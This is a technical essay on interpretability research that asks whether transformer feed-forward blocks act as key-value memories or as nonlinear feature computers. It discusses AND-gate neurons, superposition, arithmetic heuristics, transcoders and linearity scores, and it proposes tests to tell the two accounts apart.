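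These theorems show that a block could store facts this way, but not that trained language models do. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) did find that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can reach a capacity of about $md$ in some settings, with a very wide block ($m \approx d^2$). But Nichani and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in the attention matrices instead, if those have enough parameters. The observation that a model's factual knowledge grows with its size therefore doesn't show that the feed-forward blocks hold that knowledge.

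### Replacing a block with an actual table

In one case, a feed-forward block is equivalent to a lookup table. The input to Pythia's first block depends only on the current token, so a table with one row per token could replace the block. For Pythia-160m, the table would have about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers, or 38 million numbers. The block computes the same outputs with 4.7 million parameters, about an eighth as many, so it can't be storing an arbitrary, separate output for every token.

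In later blocks the input also depends on the context, so a table indexed by the current token alone can't reproduce the output. Product-key memories, which Csordás and colleagues compare with feed-forward blocks, also look up stored values but find them by similarity. They split the input into two halves and compare each half with its own short list of half-keys. Two lists of 64 half-keys give 4,096 combinations, and each combination's score is the sum of the scores of its two half-keys. The eight best combinations use only the eight best half-keys from each list, which leaves 64 candidates to check.

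Csordás and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts layers, which in these terms use only a few groups of key-value pairs per token. Their version matched or outperformed the standard model with the same total number of parameters, using a fraction of the computation. It also outperformed their improved product-key memories. Although product-key memories are designed for lookup, they worked better with ReLU, which lets matches add up, than with the original softmax, in which a stronger match reduces the weight of the others.

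## The case for treating feed-forward blocks as general nonlinear computers

When the outputs of several matching neurons add up, a block can return an output that no single neuron stores. Under the rival to the memory account, this is the normal case. Earlier layers write features (properties of the text, such as "this word is a surname") into a token's vector, and the block combines these to compute new ones. Sometimes a single neuron computes a new feature, and people can read the pattern it responds to. But many neurons may compute a feature together, and each may contribute to many features, so on this account readable neurons are a special case.

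### An AND gate and its best linear fit

Let $a$ and $b$ be two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The neuron $\max(0, a+b-1)$ outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so it computes "$a$ and $b$", which is also the product $ab$. Suppose the features are independent and each is present on a share $p$ of tokens. Least squares then gives each feature a slope of $p$:

$$ab = \underbrace{pa + pb - p^2}_{\text{best linear fit}} + \underbrace{(a-p)(b-p)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

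For $p = 1/2$, the values are:

| $a$ | $b$ | Neuron's output | Best linear fit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The linear fit's output is highest when both features are present, but it also rises when only one is. The fit's $R^2$ is $2p/(1+p)$, or 0.67 here.

OR and XOR (exactly one of the two) need a second neuron, $\max(0, a+b)$. Their remainders are the same product multiplied by −1 and −2, yet their scores differ widely:

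| Function | Formula | $R^2$ at $p=0.1$ | $R^2$ at $p=0.5$ | $R^2$ at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| OR | $\max(0, a+b) - \max(0, a+b-1)$ | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| XOR | $\max(0, a+b) - 2\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

Within each row, the weights are the same and only the frequency of the features changes. OR looks almost linear when its two features are rare because they seldom occur together, and OR equals their sum except when both are present.

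### Many ANDs from few neurons

A block that used one neuron per AND would soon run out of neurons, since a thousand features form 499,500 pairs and each block of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies how a single layer might compute more ANDs than it has neurons. Its test problem is the "universal AND", in which a network receives many binary features and has to produce the AND of every pair, given that only a few features are present at once.

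A construction with random connections shows why it helps that few features are present. Take 8,000 neurons and connect each to each of 1,000 features with probability 0.05. Every neuron counts how many of its features are present, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU. For any pair of features, about 20 neurons connect to both, and the average of those neurons serves as the reading for that pair. With three features present in total, the expected readings are:

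| Features present | Expected reading |
|---|---|
| Both of the pair and one other | 1.05 |
| One of the pair and two others | 0.10 |
| Neither of the pair and three others | 0.01 |

A cutoff at 0.5 gives the right answer for nearly every pair, so 8,000 neurons compute almost half a million ANDs. If the number of features present at once stays the same, the number of neurons needs to grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the total number of features.

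These neurons would be hard to interpret individually, even though the block as a whole would follow a simple rule. Each neuron connects to about 50 features and becomes active for any of the 1,225 pairs of those features. Silencing one neuron would slightly weaken the ANDs of all those pairs without eliminating any.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the same problem with a trainable readout layer, which stands in for later layers of a model, and reports dense circuits. So training doesn't always produce sparse wiring like the construction's. Both papers study toy problems. They make it plausible that a block could compute many more features than it has neurons, but only measurements on language models can show whether real blocks do.

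### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good test case because the correct function is known exactly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered the four basic operations and used numbers short enough to be single tokens.

The researchers identified which components matter for arithmetic by running a prompt, replacing one component's activations with those from a different prompt, and measuring how much the predicted answer shifted. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A linear classifier could not read the answer from the last position before layer 16 of 32.

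Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to recover most of the model's performance on one operation. Many of these neurons implement partial rules. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even or falls in a certain range.

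Together, rules like these can single out an answer. Suppose that for the problem 226 − 68, one neuron adds 1 to the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to all numbers ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to all numbers from 140 to 160. Then 158 scores 3 and every other number scores at most 2, even though no neuron stores the fact that 226 − 68 is 158.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the prompts that most activated the neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicts. This criterion is fairly loose, and the main results don't compare important neurons with unimportant ones. Silencing neurons gives stronger evidence. Silencing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts its rule covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and usually lowered it less on other prompts.

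Incorrectly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average than correctly answered ones, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the wrong answers. But those neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation.

The activations follow regular ranges and remainders, and a memorised table of unrelated entries would give no reason to expect this. That is better evidence against memorisation than the number of neurons. There are about 500,000 additions of two numbers whose sum is at most 1,000, and only 3,200 important neurons per operation (200 in each of 16 layers), which is too few for one neuron per sum. But the count doesn't exclude a table spread over many neurons, because the capacity results of Nichani and colleagues depend on the number of weights,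 and 3,200 neurons of this model have about 39 million.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. A blog review of the paper describes the model's method of addition as a set of learned heuristics and "lookup table" features. One such feature is active when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

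That feature is both an AND of two last digits and an entry in a lookup table. Fifty-five such entries, one for each pair of digits regardless of order, would give the last digit of every sum. People who add on paper use the same memorised table within a general procedure, so finding a lookup inside a block doesn't mean the whole task is done by lookup.

### Transcoders and the linear path

Addition has rules that researchers can guess in advance. To find out what a block computes on ordinary text, they often train a transcoder to imitate it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a wide ReLU network,

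$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and train it to minimise

$$\lVert \text{FF}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i(x).$$

The second term penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active on each token. The transcoder predicts the block's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from itself and does not model how the block produced it.

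This makes it possible to trace how one feature contributes to another in a later layer. If the earlier feature has activation $z_i$ and output vector $d_i$, and the later one has input vector $e_j$, the direct contribution is $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so the dot product describes a connection between the two features that holds for every input.

Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to work out what a randomly chosen feature in GPT-2's ninth layer responds to, without looking at the texts that activate it. The feature received input from semicolon features at the current token and, through attention, from features for surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that it marks semicolons between citations in brackets, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

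The feature adds up several earlier features and applies a threshold, much like the AND neuron. But the case study doesn't show that all of them are necessary. One could test this with semicolons that follow a surname or a year but not both.

They also examined how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In the eleventh block, the most important transcoder features respond to years in certain ranges and promote the years that follow. A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance on this task, while it took many more of the block's own neurons to do as well. With fewer than 24 units kept, the transcoder did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made the transcoder much worse, apparently because that feature promotes all years equally. Even the full transcoder did not perform as well as the original block.

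A transcoder has the same form as a ReLU block, so one can also describe it as a key-value memory. A good transcoder is evidence that the block's function breaks down into sparse parts, but not of whether those parts are stored entries or computed features.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear path around the sparse features:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2,$$

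where TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations. In tests on Pythia-160m, the path improved the imitation at no cost to the interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes that ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct the output less well than sparse autoencoders, and that the linear path solves this problem.

This is probably because sparse features are an inefficient way to copy a linear map. A ReLU feature can follow a direction $u$ only on one side of zero, so a full copy takes two features, $\max(0,u)$ and $\max(0,-u)$, and one of them is active on almost every token. In Pythia-160m's first block, the linear map needs 376 directions to reach 90% of its $R^2$. Copying them this way would keep about 376 features active per token, which is too many for a sparse code.

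The linear path also makes a good fit harder to interpret. Without any features, the path could match the best linear map, which has an average $R^2$ of 0.79 over Pythia-160m's blocks in Whipp's survey. The readable features might therefore account for only a small part of the output, even when the overall fit is good. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* leaves a closer analysis of the path to future work.

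A small change to the training would make the method useful for studying the nonlinear remainder. If one fixed $W_{\text{skip}}$ and the constant at the closed-form linear fit before training, the sparse features would fit only the remainder. The fraction of the remainder's variance they explain would then measure how much of it breaks down into sparse features. This would complement Whipp's test with sixteen products, because TopK features can be sharp thresholds and there can be thousands of them.

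### How a block changes which words matter

GPT-2's semicolon feature combines information that attention has gathered from several tokens. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) measured how feed-forward blocks change the relative weight of such information.

A block receives a single vector, but attention has made that vector a sum of contributions from different tokens. Each hidden neuron's input is therefore also such a sum, $S = x_1 + \dots + x_n$. To divide the neuron's output $\sigma(S)$ among the tokens, Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the slope along a straight path from zero to the actual input. For a sum, the result is simple:

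$$x_j\int_0^1 \sigma'(\alpha S)\,d\alpha = x_j\,\frac{\sigma(S)}{S}.$$

Each token keeps its share within a neuron, but neurons with different $S$ scale their inputs by different factors. Suppose "soap" contributes 1 to one ReLU neuron and 0 to another, "opera" contributes 1 and 3, and "the" contributes 0 and −4. The sums are 2 and −1, so the second neuron outputs 0. Before the activation function, the contribution vector of "opera" is about three times as long as that of "soap". Afterwards the two vectors are equal, and "the" contributes nothing.

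For each layer, Kobayashi and colleagues ranked all pairs of tokens by how much one contributes to the other's vector, before and after the feed-forward network. The ranking changed by an average of 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, measured as 1 minus the rank correlation. One author sorted the 50 most amplified pairs in each layer into categories. Many pairs were parts of the same word or phrase, such as "soap" and "opera". In BERT, amplification correlated only weakly with how strongly two words occur together in Wikipedia (0.06 to 0.14), so the blocks do more than amplify frequent combinations.

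These results fit the idea that blocks combine features, but blocks that store memories could produce them too. The meaning of "soap opera" doesn't follow from "soap" and "opera", so a model has to store it. A linear block can also change the relative weight of tokens, because multiplying each contribution by the same matrix can lengthen one and shorten another. Repeating the analysis with each block replaced by its best linear approximation would show how much of the change comes from the nonlinearity.

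Much of the change also disappears in later steps. The vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output in most layers, and the next normalisation shrinks coordinates where that output is unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates that normalisation shrinks most, the average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

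### What a linearity score can decide

None of this evidence uses $R^2_{\text{lin}}$, and a high or low score cannot by itself decide between the accounts. Take 100 perpendicular keys $k_i$ of length 1, and 100 perpendicular values $v_i$ of equal length. They can form two different memories:

$$\sum_i \max(0,\;k_i\cdot x - 3)\,v_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i (k_i\cdot x)\,v_i.$$

Given the input $4k_j$, the memory with sharp thresholds returns $v_j$ and the linear memory returns $4v_j$, so both retrieve the right value. On standard normal inputs, $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ is about 0.01 for the memory with sharp thresholds and exactly 1 for the linear one. Logical functions can score anywhere in between. A block that scores 0.2 might be a memory with fairly high thresholds or might compute the AND of two rare features.

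A block with a perfect score can't be computing the AND of two independent features, because it is exactly linear. A score close to 1 rules out much less. Suppose a block copies a feature that is present on half of all tokens and adds the AND of two other features, each present on a tenth of tokens. This block scores 0.97, even though the AND may be the only new thing it computes.

Whipp suggests that near-linear blocks of very low effective rank resemble single directions of a key-value memory, but does not test whether they are memories. The formula for a rank-1 linear map, $vk^\top$, matches such a direction exactly, because the map multiplies one value $v$ by the dot product of the input with one key $k$.

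However, a single AND neuron can produce the same two numbers as GPT-2's second block. If each of its two features is present on 90% of tokens, its best linear map has rank 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.95. The key may also have little to do with knowledge. The high score of GPT-2's third block possibly comes from very long output vectors on first tokens, in which case its one entry would only mark the start of the text.

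Whipp also reports a "conjunction index", which measures how far a response collapses when one hides either half of the input features. It is 0 for a linear map and about 0.90 for the small GELU network trained to imitate the blocks. The index can detect an AND, but it can't distinguish one from a stored pattern. In the sharp memory above, hiding half of a key's pattern would typically reduce the match from 4 to about 2, which is below the threshold of 3, so the output would drop to zero too.

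Balogh claims that whether nonlinearity matters depends on context rather than on the token's identity. This doesn't rule out a lookup, which would also depend on context because the keys in Geva and colleagues' account match whole stretches of text.

The evidence for the claim is also thin outside the last layer. Balogh's gates, which predict where the linear map is good enough, had these AUCs (0.5 is chance):

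| Layer of GPT-2 Medium | Token embedding only | Rest of the input only | Whole input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.536 |
| 12 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| 23 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.609 |

In layers 1 and 12, the word alone predicts almost as well as everything else. Balogh obtained the "context" part by subtracting the embedding from the block's input. This subtraction is enough to explain the negative cosine between the two parts, about −0.35, which Balogh interprets as a sign that context overwrites the token's identity. If the input and the embedding were perpendicular, the subtraction alone would produce a cosine of minus the embedding's length divided by the context part's length. With the reported lengths, that is −0.49 in layer 1 and −0.32 in layer 23.

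### One neuron, two descriptions

The AND neuron is also a key-value pair. Its key matches inputs with both features, its threshold excludes inputs with only one, and its output vector is the value. The arithmetic neuron for results between 150 and 180 fits both descriptions equally well, and Nikankin and colleagues introduce such neurons as key-value memories.

In their broadest forms, both accounts fit any feed-forward block. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough ReLU block can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, and such a block can always be written in terms of keys and values. A lookup table is also a nonlinear function. The accounts make different predictions only when they include more specific claims, for example that each token uses few entries, that each entry works independently of the others, or that the same neurons serve many different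 combinations of features.

Balogh describes GPT-2's last block both in terms of keys and values and as a program of logical rules. In the first description, the seven usually active neurons are keys that match most inputs and whose values largely cancel, and neuron 2123 is a "meta-key" that matches when the others disagree. In the second, one rule is that neuron 2821 is active and seven other neurons are not. This pattern is 41 times as common among slightly nonlinear tokens as among the most linear ones, and it occurs mostly on function words such as "the" and "is".

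That rule describes a pattern in the block's activations, but the block doesn't evaluate it. The neurons all receive the same input, none receives another's output, and the block adds up their contributions. Only a later layer could compute the AND of those eight conditions from the block's output.

Combinations that the model has never seen would provide a better test. One could train a small model on additions and withhold some of them in two ways. In the easier version, the model never sees 36 + 59 but does see other sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9. In the harder version, it never sees any sum with those two last digits. Three possible mechanisms predict different results for the last digit of the answer:

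| Mechanism | Only 36 + 59 withheld | All sums ending in 6 and 9 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One stored entry per addition | Fails | Fails |
| A table of last digits | Succeeds | Fails |
| Sines and cosines, as in the small network for modular addition | Succeeds | Can succeed |

Nikankin and colleagues' models get some prompts wrong, but the knockout experiments did not distinguish sums that appear in the training text from sums that don't. Withholding some sums during training would make that distinction possible for a small model, though not for Llama.

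The test works for addition because a rule determines the missing answers, but it doesn't work for isolated facts. A model can't infer the capital of Ireland from other countries' capitals, so a model that answers correctly without help from its prompt must have stored the answer, in its feed-forward blocks or elsewhere. The same block could therefore both store capitals and compute new features for arithmetic.
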